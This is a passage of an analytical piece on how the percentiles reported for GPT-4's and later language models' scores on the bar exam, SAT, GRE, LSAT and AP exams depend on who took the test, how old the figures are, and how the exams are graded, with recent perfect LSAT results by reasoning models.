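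The larger share of repeaters accounts for 13 points of the difference between July and February. It can't account for the rest, because GPT-4 would reach only the 89th percentile even in a group made up entirely of these repeaters.

One reason for the remaining gap is that February's first-timers are weaker than July's. In Illinois, 62% of first-timers and 35% of repeaters passed in February 2023, while July's pass rate was 68% even with repeaters included. The overall February rate of 43% implies that about 70% of the candidates were repeaters. Given these pass rates, Illinois's pass mark of 266 and a standard deviation of 34, a score of 298 is at about the 74th percentile of February's first-timers and the 91st of its repeaters, which puts it at about the 86th percentile of all February candidates.

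The other likely reason is that February scores are closer together. NCBE's *The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)* lists a standard deviation of 15.2 for February and 17.1 for July. If the totals are also less spread out, with a standard deviation of about 30, fewer February candidates reach 298 and the estimate rises to about 88, one point below the Illinois chart's 89. That gap could come from differences between Illinois's old exam and the UBE, or between 2019 and 2023, but this estimate is too rough to tell which. Either way, the 90th percentile is about where a score of 298 falls in February.

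### How much the assumptions matter

The 62nd percentile depends on a normal curve, a borrowed standard deviation and one state's pass rate, and each of these could be wrong.

It seems reasonable to assume that scores follow a normal curve. On the Illinois July chart, which reflects real scores, the median is about 282, the 90th percentile is 38 points higher and the 10th is about 39 points lower, so the distribution is nearly symmetrical. The chart suggests a standard deviation closer to 30 than to 34, but that would only move GPT-4 from the 62nd percentile of first-time takers to the 64th.

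For each half of the exam, Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores are as spread out as those of all July takers. They are probably less spread out, because the spread for all takers also includes the gap between first-timers and repeaters. Removing that gap reduces the MBE standard deviation from 17.1 to about 15.7. With this adjustment, GPT-4 would rise from the 79th percentile to the 82nd on the MBE and fall from the 42nd to the 40th on the written half.

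Using New York is more questionable, because Martínez combined the state's pass rate with a national mean. If New York's first-time takers are weaker or stronger than the national average, that difference distorts the estimated spread. This would change GPT-4's percentile only modestly, though. A failure rate of 20% instead of 26% would give a standard deviation of about 26 and put GPT-4 at the 66th percentile, while 30% would put it at the 60th. In an earlier version of the paper, Martínez derived the spread from the Illinois July chart instead, and he reports similar results.

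An error in the mean would change the estimate more. If first-timers averaged 5 points less in total than estimated, GPT-4 would be at about the 67th percentile. Martínez thinks any error in his mean for the written half favors GPT-4, because on the Illinois chart a score of 145 was at the 61st percentile on the MBE but the 59th on the essays. Together, these uncertainties might move the estimate of 62 by five or six points in either direction, which would still leave it far below 90.

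The estimates for passers are less certain. To rank GPT-4 among passers on each half, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on that half, as though they had all failed the exam. But a candidate can make up for weak essays with a strong MBE, as GPT-4 did. Martínez calls the assumption implausible but expects the errors on the two halves to balance out. That seems doubtful for the written half, because the method leaves out passers who scored below 135 on it, and GPT-4 outscored all of them there. If the correlation between the halves is between 0.6 and 0.8, a rough calculation puts GPT-4's writing at about the 20th percentile of passers instead of the 15th, which is still poor.

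GPT-4's percentile among passers also depends on the pass mark. Its total would be at about the 51st percentile with a mark of 260, as in Minnesota, and at about the 43rd with Arizona's 273. FindLaw reports that five states lowered their marks in 2023, and that Washington's supreme court lowered its mark by six points retroactively, which let some people who had failed since 2020 reapply without retaking the exam. Lowering the mark adds low scorers to the group of passers and so raises GPT-4's percentile within it.

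Martínez's passers also include only people who passed on their first attempt. In ABA Journal's *Repeat test-takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam*, the NCBE's Bob Schwartz says that 92.15% of the 2023 law graduates who took a bar exam passed within two years. If about 69% pass on the first attempt and another 23% later, the comparison leaves out a quarter of each year's new lawyers. Under the same assumptions about repeaters as before, GPT-4 scores higher than about 68% of the repeaters who pass. Including them puts it at about the 51st percentile of all new lawyers, so "about the middle of those who pass" is a reasonable description.

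### Which group makes the best comparison

Katz and Bommarito, two of the researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam, told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, when law students may have been learning more. But they agreed with Martínez that converting any score to a percentile is difficult without published score distributions.

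Their first reason concerns GPT-4's score, not the comparison group. To reach the 90th percentile, GPT-4 would have needed about 320 points among July takers, 332 among first-timers and 340 among passers. Since it scored 158 on the MBE, it would have needed an average mark on the written half of about 4.9, 5.2 or 5.5 out of 6, respectively, by the researchers' own conversion. The researchers gave its written answers an average of 4.2.

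The second reason is weaker still. For 298 to be at the 90th percentile in July, the average total would have to be about 254, which is 28 points below the 2018 Illinois median and would mean a fall of about 14 points on the MBE. The July MBE average has since moved by a point or two from year to year, and in 2025 it was the highest since 2013, excluding the disrupted exams of 2020, according to NCBE (2025). Neither reason addresses Martínez's main objection, which is that most February candidates have already failed the exam. The two researchers told Reuters that they would correct some misunderstandings in the final version of their paper. In the main text of that version, published in 2024, Katz and colleagues compare GPT-4's total with the pass marks and give no percentile for the exam as a whole.

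There is still a case for including repeaters, since OpenAI wrote "test takers", which covers them. The LSAT's percentiles also include everyone who took the test, and the equivalent for the bar exam would be everyone who sat it over a full year. About 47,000 people took the MBE in July 2025 and 18,000 in February 2026, so February accounts for about 28% of the total. Weighting the two Illinois percentiles accordingly puts GPT-4 at about the 74th percentile, which is probably the fairest figure to compare with the others in OpenAI's table.

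However, it counts some people more than once. A candidate who fails in July, fails again in February and passes the following July appears three times, twice with a failing score. Martínez therefore prefers first-timers, who each appear once. They are the better choice for comparing GPT-4 with people who have just finished law school.

People who passed the bar exam are the natural comparison group when the question is how GPT-4 compares with lawyers. Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, reports on a talk to the New York State Bar Association in which Martínez made this argument. Martínez also pointed out that the exam gives candidates little reason to aim for a high score. Someone who has to run a mile in seven minutes for a military fitness test might not train to run it any faster. If he is right, all the percentiles here somewhat overstate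 GPT-4's ability relative to people, because the human test takers were trying to pass rather than to get the highest score they could. The effect may be small, since candidates don't know in advance how hard they will find the exam, and sensible ones prepare to score above the passing mark.

### The candidates of 2025 and 2026

GPT-4's score has stayed the same since 2023, but different people now take the exam. The MBE figures below come from NCBE announcements.

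| Exam | Takers | Mean MBE score | Likely repeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 46,959 | 142.4 | 23% |
| February 2026 | 18,063 | 131.2 | 71% |
| July 2026 | 44,472 | 140.7 | 24% |

The shares of repeaters are estimates because the NCBE identifies repeaters by matching candidate numbers and biographic details, which jurisdictions have not used consistently (NCBE, 2026). In February 2025, California replaced the MBE with its own multiple-choice questions, so Californians who sat a bar exam for the first time that February and tried again in July appear in the July 2025 data as first-timers.

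If total scores average twice the MBE mean, the average total in February 2026 would have been about 262. With a standard deviation of 30, GPT-4's 298 would have been at about the 88th percentile, so a claim of "around the top 10%" would still be roughly right for a February exam. With a standard deviation of 34, the same score would have been at about the 65th percentile in July 2025 and the 69th in July 2026, when candidates did worse.

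It isn't clear why they did worse. NCBE (2026) rules out two explanations. Ten jurisdictions had stopped using the MBE, but average scores over time are nearly identical with or without them. The mix of first-timers and repeaters had also hardly changed. An increase of one percentage point in the share of repeaters, who score about 16 points lower, reduces the mean by only 0.16 points, about a tenth of the fall. The NCBE describes the result as consistent with the past five years. July 2025 scores were unusually high, so part of the fall may be a return to normal.

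Others suspect changes in how students learn. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* notes that scores fell even though this class had entered law school with higher LSAT scores and college grades. It quotes Derek Muller, a Notre Dame law professor, who told Reuters that the decline would fuel speculation that students who rely on AI in law school may not be learning the basics, and that students who get extra time on law school exams may struggle when bar examiners don't allow it. Muller cautioned that it was too early to tell. If students' reliance on AI is lowering scores, it is also part of the reason models' percentiles are rising.

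Pass rates also differ widely between states, which a national average doesn't show. In Georgia, the July pass rate fell from 73.3% in 2025 to 64% in 2026, according to Law360's *Georgia's July Bar Exam Pass Rate Drops to 64%*. In February 2026, the rates in the ABA Journal's report ranged from 25% in New Hampshire to 73% in Mississippi, with New York and Illinois both at 41%. The 90th percentile figure was based on a chart from a single state, and another state's chart could have given quite a different result.

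The ten jurisdictions that dropped the MBE in July 2026 had switched to its replacement, the NextGen UBE. The new exam takes nine hours instead of twelve and tests skills such as legal research and client counseling alongside legal knowledge. Its scores run from 500 to 750. NCBE (2025) recommends a pass mark between 610 and 620, which corresponds to 260 to 270 on the old scale, a difference of 350 points. Adding 350 points to GPT-4's 298 would give 648, but this is only a guess, because the NCBE's announcement gives equivalent scores only around the pass mark and GPT-4 never took the new exam.

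In the law review article *Breaking the Cycle*, Foster and Gutowski object to the new scale's use of recent graduates' UBE scores as the baseline for future standards, because examiners set those scores partly by comparing candidates with each other. They would prefer examiners to mark against a fixed rubric that describes minimum competence. A model's result would then be easier to interpret without a percentile, since the mark would show how well the answer met the rubric.

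For now, the new exam will make percentiles harder to estimate. Only 2,640 people completed the first one, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). They came from places as different as Missouri, Guam and Palau, and 647 candidates in Washington could not start because of a fault at the venue. Candidates also receive a single score, without the separate multiple-choice and writing results that Martínez needed to show how differently GPT-4 ranked on the two halves. The old UBE runs for the last time in February 2028. Most of the remaining jurisdictions will have left it by then, so its final candidates will be a smaller and probably less typical group than the one GPT-4 was compared with in 2023.

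## Who sits the SAT, GRE, LSAT and AP exams, and how that sets the percentile

The SAT, GRE, LSAT and AP exams all have official score distributions, so nobody has to work out percentiles from pass rates, as Martínez did for the bar exam. But official percentiles for the same score can still differ widely. GPT-4's 163 on GRE Quantitative was at about the 80th percentile in OpenAI's table and is now at the 60th. A percentile can change because different people take the exam or because the examiners change what earns a grade. It also depends on how the exam board builds its table, such as whether it counts people or sittings.

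### The SAT's two reference populations

College Board publishes two percentiles for every SAT score. According to its *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles*, the user percentile comes from the actual scores of students who graduated from high school in the past three school years. The national percentile comes from a research study of 11th- and 12th-graders. College Board weights the study's results to represent all US students in those grades, including those who wouldn't normally take the SAT.

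| Score | OpenAI's percentile | User percentile now | National percentile now |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Reading and Writing: 710 | ~93rd | 94th | 97th |
| GPT-4, Math: 700 | ~89th | 91st | 95th |
| GPT-3.5, Reading and Writing: 670 | ~87th | 88th | 93rd |
| GPT-3.5, Math: 590 | ~70th | 73rd | 79th |

OpenAI wrote that it used score distributions for "test-takers", which suggests that it used the user percentiles. Its four figures are also closer to the current user percentiles, which they fall below by 1 to 3 points, than to the national ones, which they fall below by 4 to 9. The small differences from the user percentiles probably come from older data, since OpenAI cited a College Board guide and a test-preparation site, both from 2022.

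For GPT-4, switching to the national sample adds only 3 or 4 percentile points. That is a bigger difference than it looks, because so few people score this high. About 6% of actual test takers scored above 710 in Reading and Writing, compared with 3% of the national sample.

SAT takers outscore the national sample of students at the median but score lower toward the bottom of the scale. The median total score is about 1020 among takers and 1010 nationally, while a total of 800 is at the 17th percentile of takers and the 14th nationally. The takers therefore include larger shares of both weak and strong students. The larger share of weak students is not very surprising, since most students now take the SAT at school on a school day, and some of them presumably have no plans to apply to a selective college.

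The national percentiles also seem slightly too high for top scores. About 3% of test takers score above 1500, or some 60,000 students in a class of 2 million. Only about 1% of the national sample does, which would be about 40,000 of the roughly 4 million students in a school year. The national total can't be smaller, since it includes the students who take the SAT. Rounding may explain part of the mismatch, and students taking the real test have probably prepared more than students in a study. The user percentile is therefore safer to quote for GPT-4.

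College Board's SAT percentiles count everyone with an equal or lower score, while the GRE and LSAT tables count only lower scores. If the SAT tables also counted only lower scores, GPT-4 would be at the 92nd percentile of users in Reading and Writing and the 90th in Math. Repeat sittings should have little effect, because College Board groups students by graduating class. Its annual reports on each class count every student once, using the latest score, and the percentile table probably does the same.

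### Why 169 and 163 were so far apart on the GRE

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 169 on GRE Verbal, about the 99th percentile, and 163 on GRE Quantitative, about the 80th. Both sections use a 130-to-170 scale, but ETS advises against comparing scores from different sections directly because it scales each one separately.

ETS created the GRE's Verbal and Quantitative scales in 2011 and set both to an average of 150 and a standard deviation of 8.75, according to its *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025). If scores had followed a normal curve, a 163 would then have been at about the 93rd percentile in either section. The averages have since moved apart, to 151.2 in Verbal and 157.6 in Quantitative among people who tested between July 2021 and June 2024, according to ETS's *GRE General Test Interpretive Data* (2025).

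This drift explains most of the gap between GPT-4's verbal and quantitative percentiles. In ETS's *GRE General Test Interpretive Data* for 2014 to 2017, a 163 was at the 93rd percentile in Verbal but the 83rd in Quantitative. If the candidates had been no better at the quantitative questions than at the verbal ones, GPT-4's quantitative score of 163 would have been at about the 93rd percentile, only 6 points below its verbal result. The other 13 points of the gap come from the candidates' stronger performance on the quantitative questions.

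The same people sit both GRE sections, but as a group they are better at the mathematics. The quantitative questions cover arithmetic, algebra, geometry and data analysis, which engineering applicants have used for years. The verbal questions test reading and vocabulary in English, a second language for many applicants from abroad. Test Ninjas' *GRE Score Percentile Calculator*, a page on a test-preparation site, also attributes the high quantitative scores to international students and applicants in science and engineering.

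GPT-4's quantitative percentile has fallen a long way since. The last row below uses ETS's most recent figures, as Test Ninjas reproduces them.

| People who tested | Quantitative 163 | Verbal 163 | Writing 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 to June 2017 | 83rd | 93rd | 59th |
| July 2020 to June 2023 | 63rd | 91st | 59th |
| July 2021 to June 2024 | 60th | 91st | 63rd |
| July 2022 to June 2025 | 60th | 90th | 63rd |

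The second row comes from ETS's *GRE General Test Interpretive Data* (2024) and covers 2020–2023, which includes March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Among people who took the GRE in those years, a 163 was at the 63rd percentile. OpenAI cited a test-preparation site's 2021 list, which described earlier candidates, so the 80th percentile was already well out of date when OpenAI published it. OpenAI could not have used the 2020–2023 figures because that period hadn't ended, but a 2021 list was an old source when the percentiles were falling this fast.

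GPT-4 would have needed a 168 to reach the 80th percentile in the 2021–2024 table. By OpenAI's conversion formula, that means 38 correct answers out of 40 instead of 33. Top scores are also becoming more common. In the most recent figures, about 11% of candidates get a perfect 170 in Quantitative, so that score is only at the 89th percentile.

GPT-4's percentiles on the other two GRE sections have not fallen. A 169 in Verbal is still at the 99th percentile, and a 4 in Writing has risen from the 54th in OpenAI's table to the 63rd. GPT-4's Writing score now ranks slightly above its mathematics score, which was 26 percentile points ahead there. Part of the change in Writing may be due to ETS dropping one of the two essay tasks in September 2023. The Writing scale is also coarse, and most people score between 3 and 4.5, so a small shift in scores moves many candidates past a given mark.

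The weaker models' percentiles in Quantitative also fell in the 2021–2024 table. GPT-3.5's score of 147 went from about the 25th percentile to the 17th. The version of GPT-4 that couldn't see images scored 157, which OpenAI placed at about the 62nd percentile and which is now at the 42nd.

### Why GRE Quantitative percentiles fell

Test Ninjas mainly blames optional admissions tests. It argues that when graduate programs stop requiring the GRE, only confident applicants send in scores, and weaker candidates drop out of the comparison. The number of GRE test takers fell 45%, from 467,277 in the year to June 2020 to 256,215 in the year to June 2024, according to ETS's *A Snapshot of the Individuals Who Took the GRE General Test*.

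A 163 in Quantitative lost 23 percentile points between the first and last rows of the table, while a 163 in Verbal lost about 3. Verbal scores should have risen more if weaker candidates of all kinds had stopped taking the test, so a change in the kind of applicant fits these figures better. Perhaps the programs that still want GRE scores are disproportionately mathematical, or a larger share of candidates now comes from countries where applicants do especially well in mathematics.

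The shorter test that ETS introduced in September 2023 can't be the main cause, because a score of 163 had already dropped to the 63rd percentile among people who tested before then.

Repeat sittings don't seem to distort the GRE percentile table much. ETS says the table covers all individuals who tested, but not whether someone who tested twice counts twice. Within a single testing year, each person seems to count once. The ETS snapshot keeps only a person's most recent scores from each testing year, and its counts for the three years to June 2024 add up to 916,890. The percentile table has 925,853 Writing scores for the same period, only 1% more, and the difference would almost certainly be larger if ETS had included every sitting. Someone who tested in two different years probably appears twice.

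### The LSAT and its repeaters

On the LSAT, GPT-4's score of 163 has fallen from about the 88th percentile to the 80th. The newer figure comes from LSAC's *LSAT Percentile Table* for the testing years 2023–24 to 2025–26. GPT-3.5's score of 149 has fallen from about the 40th percentile to the 33rd.

OpenAI lists sources for its SAT, AP, GRE and biology olympiad percentiles, but none for the LSAT. Its LSAT percentile matches candidates from before the pandemic. Kelly and Morgan (2026), in *LSAT Performance with Regional, Gender, Racial/Ethnic, Repeater, and Accommodation Breakdowns*, report an average of 150.9 and a standard deviation of 10.1 for 2018–19. On a normal curve, that puts a score of 163 at about the 88th percentile. By 2024–25 the average had risen to 152.7 and the standard deviation to 11.0, putting the same score at about the 83rd. The higher average and wider spread explain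 much of the drop in percentile.

OpenAI's LSAT percentile for GPT-4 was also out of date, though less so than its GRE percentile. A 163 is at the 83rd percentile in LSAC's *LSAT Percentile Table* for 2021 to 2024, whose middle year includes GPT-4's release. GPT-4 would now need a 166 to match OpenAI's figure of about the 88th percentile.

LSAC counts scores instead of people, so someone who takes the LSAT three times within the period appears in the table three times. In 2024–25, 123,973 people took 172,819 tests, and about half of those tests were repeats, up from 41% in 2018–19.

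Counting repeat test-takers slightly lowers GPT-4's percentile on the LSAT, but raises it on the bar exam, where repeaters have failed before. The LSAT has no pass mark, so people with respectable scores retake it in the hope of getting into a better school. In 2024–25, first-time takers averaged 152.3 and second-time takers 153.6. The second-time takers had improved by an average of 2.4 points, so they had averaged about 151.2 on their first attempt, a little below the average for first-time takers. A rough calculation suggests that GPT-4 would gain one or two percentile points if LSAC counted only first attempts, a far smaller effect than excluding repeaters has on the bar exam.

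Repeaters don't explain the rising average either, because the average for first-time takers rose by 1.6 points between 2018–19 and 2024–25, almost as much as the average for the whole group. The explanation for the GRE doesn't apply to the LSAT, since the number of LSAT takers reached a record in 2024–25. Kelly and Morgan warn against drawing causal conclusions from their data, because people choose whether to take the test. More practice material and better preparation are obvious possible explanations, but the data can't confirm them.

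LSAT scores also vary with the season. First-time test takers averaged 154.3 in the July-to-September quarter of 2024–25 and 150.4 in the January-to-March quarter. A percentile table for one winter sitting would have given GPT-4 a higher percentile, much as the February chart did on the bar exam. LSAC avoids this by pooling scores from three full years.

Most people in the newest table took a different version of the LSAT from GPT-4. In August 2024, LSAC replaced Analytical Reasoning, the logic puzzle section, with a second section of Logical Reasoning. GPT-4's exam had 100 questions, which suggests it used the older format, with four scored sections, that LSAC dropped in May 2020. The current test has fewer than 80 scored questions. LSAC adjusts scores so that a 163 represents the same level on every version. But that adjustment is based on human candidates, and a model could be unusually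 good or bad at the section LSAC removed.

### Score bands on the AP exams

AP exams take place once a year, and OpenAI used the 2022 score distributions, so each student counts only once in each subject and repeat sittings are not an issue. However, the percentiles are coarse because the scale has only five grades.

GPT-4 earned a 5, the highest possible grade, in AP Biology. Because 85% of students in 2022 earned a lower grade, a 5 covered the 85th to the 100th percentile. OpenAI reported the whole range in its table but plotted only the lower end in its bar chart, to be conservative, so GPT-4 appears there at the 85th percentile. It was probably well above that, since it answered 97% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

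The lower end of a percentile band is the share of students who scored lower, which is how ETS and LSAC define a percentile. The upper end also includes students who got the same score, which is how College Board defines a percentile for the SAT. On exams with many possible scores, the two definitions usually differ by only a few percentile points, such as about 3 for a 163 on the LSAT. They differ by 36 for a 3 in AP Physics 2, which ran from the 30th to the 66th percentile.

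So many AP Calculus BC students earn a 5 that the percentile band for that score starts at the 59th percentile. Because the chart plots the lower end of each band, a model with a perfect paper would appear only slightly better than average.

The bands also make it hard to tell how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. In Biology, GPT-3.5 got a 4, between the 62nd and 85th percentiles. GPT-4's 5 could mean a gain of anywhere from almost nothing to 38 percentile points, depending on where the models were within their bands. In Art History, Environmental Science and Psychology, both models got a 5, the highest score, so the chart shows no improvement, although GPT-4 may well have written better papers in all three subjects.

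### The same grade in Calculus BC and US History

The percentile for a given AP grade varies greatly between subjects. The table gives the 2022 percentile bands for a grade of 4, taken from the results of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

| AP exam | Percentiles covered by a 4 | Students who earned a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculus BC | 43rd–59th | 41% |
| Microeconomics | 60th–82nd | 18% |
| Biology | 62nd–85th | 15% |
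| World History | 65th–87th | 13% |
| Chemistry | 71st–88th | 12% |
| US History | 74th–89th | 11% |
| US Government | 77th–88th | 12% |

A 4 in Calculus BC was higher than the scores of 43% of the students who took the exam, while a 4 in US History was higher than those of 74%. (GPT-4 got the 4 in US History without images and a 5 with them.) Self-selection is one likely reason for the gap. Calculus BC covers more than a first college course in calculus, and most students who take it in high school have been ahead in mathematics for years. Nearly all American students study US history in high school, so the AP version draws on a much broader group.

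But the bands alone can't show whether a subject has strong students or generous grading. If examiners set a low cutoff for a 5 in one subject, many students will reach it even if they are no better than students in other subjects.

Recent changes at the College Board show how much AP grading matters. For a long time, a small panel of professors and teachers recommended the grade boundaries in each subject. Since 2022, the College Board has been moving subjects to a method it calls evidence-based standard setting, which uses judgments and data from many more college instructors. It argues that AP grades should match what the same work would earn in college, and that in some subjects they had become too harsh. Critics call the result grade inflation.

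US History changed over in 2024. The share of students with a 3 or higher jumped from 48% to 72% in a single year, far more than students could plausibly have improved. About 13% earned a 5 and another 33% a 4. Recomputing the band for a 4 gives

lower end = 100 − 13 − 33 = 54

upper end = 100 − 13 = 87

A 4 in US History thus went from the 74th–89th percentile to about the 54th–87th. The lower end fell by 20 points, most of the 31-point gap between US History and Calculus BC in 2022. Strict grading seems to have made a 4 in US History so rare as much as the broad group of students did.

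The band for a 4 became wider because weaker papers that would previously have earned a 3 now earn a 4. A paper that beat 80% of students under the old boundaries could still beat 80% under the new ones, so GPT-4's paper would not necessarily rank lower among the papers of 2024. On the GRE and LSAT, by contrast, the exam boards try to keep the meaning of a score constant, so when a score's percentile falls, the same performance ranks lower among current candidates.

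### GPT-4's scores in later official tables

The last column below gives the main reason OpenAI's percentile differs from the later one. For the SAT, the user percentiles have hardly changed, and the larger difference is between College Board's two populations. On GRE Quantitative, 17 points of the 20-point drop had already occurred among people who tested between 2020 and 2023. The equivalent on the LSAT is 5 of the 8 points, so most of the difference on both tests comes from the age of the figures OpenAI used.

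| GPT-4's score | OpenAI, 2023 | Later official percentile | People covered | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Reading and Writing, 710 | ~93rd | 94th of users, 97th nationally | Last three graduating classes; national sample | How the table is built |
| SAT Math, 700 | ~89th | 91st of users, 95th nationally | Last three graduating classes; national sample | How the table is built |
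| GRE Verbal, 169 | ~99th | 99th | July 2022 to June 2025 | No difference |
| GRE Quantitative, 163 | ~80th | 60th | July 2022 to June 2025 | Who takes the test |
| GRE Writing, 4 | ~54th | 63rd | July 2022 to June 2025 | Who takes the test, possibly the shorter format |
| LSAT, 163 | ~88th | 80th | 2023–24 to 2025–26 | Who takes the test |
| AP US History without images, 4 | 74th–89th | about 54th–87th | 2024 | How grades are set |

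## Exam results of models after GPT-4

### From percentiles to accuracy

Anthropic released its Claude 3 models a year after GPT-4's launch and tested them on several of the same exams. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) lists scaled scores for the LSAT and GRE, the percentage of correct answers for the MBE, and points for mathematics contests, but no percentiles. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the three models, scored 161 on the LSAT, two points below GPT-4. On the GRE, it scored slightly lower than GPT-4 in Quantitative (159) and Verbal (166) but one point higher in Writing (5). It answered 85% of the MBE questions correctly, compared with GPT-4's 75.7%.

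The missing percentiles are easy to estimate. If LSAT scores follow a normal distribution with the means and standard deviations that Kelly and Morgan report, a 161 was at about the 84th percentile in 2018–19 and the 77th in 2024–25. For the MBE, extending Martínez's conversions from GPT-4's results puts 85% at a scaled score of about 172, around the 95th percentile of first-time takers. GPT-4 was at the 79th percentile on this half of the bar exam. Anthropic could have reported a top 5% result, with a better reference population than OpenAI's, but did not.

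However, raw scores can hide a poor result. The AMC mathematics contests award 1.5 points for each skipped question, so a blank paper with 25 questions scores 37.5. In Anthropic's table, Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle model in the Claude 3 family, scores 24 on the AMC 10 and GPT-4 scores 36, both lower than a blank paper.

OpenAI also moved away from percentiles in September 2024, when it announced o1, a reasoning model. Such a model learns to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) charts accuracy on "human exams" and gives percentiles only for programming contests.

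Accuracy doesn't depend on a reference population, so nobody can make a model look better by choosing a weaker one. Some readers still wanted to compare o1 with people, so they converted its accuracies themselves. The technology site Notebookcheck treated them as school grades and called about 80% on the LSAT and several AP exams a B. That is too harsh for the AP exams, since GPT-4 had earned a 5 in AP Macroeconomics with less than 80% of the points. Thompson (2024), a commentator on AI, compared o1's 95.6% on the LSAT with the 95% that Mensa requires and concluded that o1 would qualify. Mensa's figure is a percentile rather than a share of correct answers. His conclusion was probably still right, since Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Unhobbles o1, Epitomizing the Relentless Pace of AI Progress* (2024) used past LSAT data to place o1 at the 98th or 99th percentile.

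A model's percentile in programming contests depends heavily on the other contestants. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, to which countries send their best secondary-school programmers. The model placed at the 49th percentile there but at the 93rd on Codeforces, which is open to anyone. Raising the limit on submissions per problem from the 50 that contestants get to 10,000 increased its olympiad score from 213 points to 362, enough for a gold medal.

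OpenAI also wrote that o1's score of 13.9 out of 15 on the AIME, an invitational mathematics contest, placed it among the top 500 US students. That result came from using a scoring program to choose from 1,000 attempts at each problem. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 11.1, still far above the human median of 5 that Thompson cites. The AIME admits only high scorers from the AMC contests, so that median is for a selected group of students.

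By 2026, OpenAI was also comparing models with people by how long tasks take people. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real software issues from GitHub. For another coding test, Expert-SWE, it gives an estimated median completion time of 20 hours for a person. A scale of hours has no fixed maximum, because developers can always add longer tasks. Like a percentile, though, it depends on the reference population, because an expert and a beginner need very different amounts of time for the same task.

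### The perfect LSAT score

The most detailed exam results for later models come from outside researchers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on the April 2025 LSAT, which LSAC later disclosed. The test has 50 Logical Reasoning questions and 27 Reading Comprehension questions. According to the training cutoffs Ku lists, every model's training data ended before the test was given, so the models could not have memorized it.

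Ku tried three prompts. The plain prompt asked for the answer, the structured prompt told the model to act as an LSAT instructor and follow a set method, and the letter-only prompt allowed only a letter as the reply. Ku also ran 1,037 questions from ten older tests, which the models may have seen in training. The table gives the number of wrong answers on the 2025 test and the accuracy on the older questions with the plain prompt.

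| Model | Wrong of 77, plain prompt | Wrong, structured prompt | Wrong, letter only | Accuracy on 1,037 older questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 98.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 1 | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 97.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0 | 1 | 3 | 97.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 36 | 31 | 23 | 63.2% |
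| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 34 | 38 | 38 | 56.7% |

Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, both from Chinese companies, each answered every question on the 2025 test correctly in at least one run. These are the first documented perfect papers by a language model on an officially disclosed LSAT. A perfect paper doesn't mean that a model is the best, since GPT-5 never produced one but did best on the 1,037 older questions, where Kimi came last of the five leading models. A model that gets 97.2% of questions right has about a one in nine chance of a perfect paper on 77 questions, if its errors are independent. Kimi made two errors when Ku ran the 2025 test again. Ku reports 25 runs of this test by the five leading models, including one with the answer choices shuffled. Three were perfect, and the worst had five errors.

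Memorization doesn't seem to explain the results on the older questions. If the models had memorized the answers, they should have done clearly worse on the 2025 test, but Kimi, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4 did slightly better on it with the plain prompt. The wording of the prompt changed the leading models' accuracy on the 1,037 questions by less than one percentage point, because they made few errors that better instructions could fix. GPT-4's MBE accuracy, by contrast, had varied by almost nine points between Martínez's bare and elaborate prompts.

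Ku could switch off the thinking phase in only two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Without it, GPT-5 fell from 98.7% to 93.5% on the 2025 test, and Claude fell from 98.7% to 90.9%. On the larger set, GPT-5 fell from 98.8% to 95.5% (from about 12 errors to 47), and Claude fell from 97.9% to 95.4% (from about 22 errors to 48). Nearly all of Claude's loss on the larger set was in Logical Reasoning.

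Ku concludes that a model must reason, not just be larger, to get a perfect score. That is plausible for the last few questions, but both models still got over 90% right with thinking off, compared with GPT-4's 76% on an older LSAT. Most of the improvement since GPT-4 therefore does not depend on a separate thinking phase. Some of it may still come from training in reasoning, which affects the model even when that phase is off.

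A written chain of thought is not enough by itself either. The two models at the bottom of the table are about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1 and learned to imitate its reasoning. They write in the same format but often miss the gap in the argument that the question is about. In a pilot experiment, Ku trained a scorer on official LSAT explanations and used it to choose the best of five attempts by the smaller model. This raised the model's accuracy on the 2025 test from 51.9% to 63.6%, still well below GPT-4's accuracy on the older exam.

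### Percentiles at the ceiling

Percentiles don't show most of these differences. GPT-5 made one error, but its result converts to a scaled score of 180, the same as Kimi's, which had no errors. Four of the eight models therefore earned the maximum score with the plain prompt. For comparison, Ku gives the median LSAT score of students admitted to Harvard Law School as 174.

Error counts are more informative when scores are near the maximum. Ku had each model answer every question five times and took the most common answer. For GPT-5 on the larger set, this raised accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%, removing 18 of about 28 errors. Ku calls the gain negligible, and it would make little or no difference to a percentile, but someone who relies on the model's answers would notice it.

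The percentile for a perfect score shows only what share of test takers scored below the maximum. Thompson reports that o1-preview, an early version of o1, earned all 76 points on a new Dutch high-school mathematics exam. Only 24 of 16,414 students had done so, which puts a perfect score at the 99.9th percentile. A perfect score on GRE Quantitative is only at the 89th percentile because many more test takers get one.

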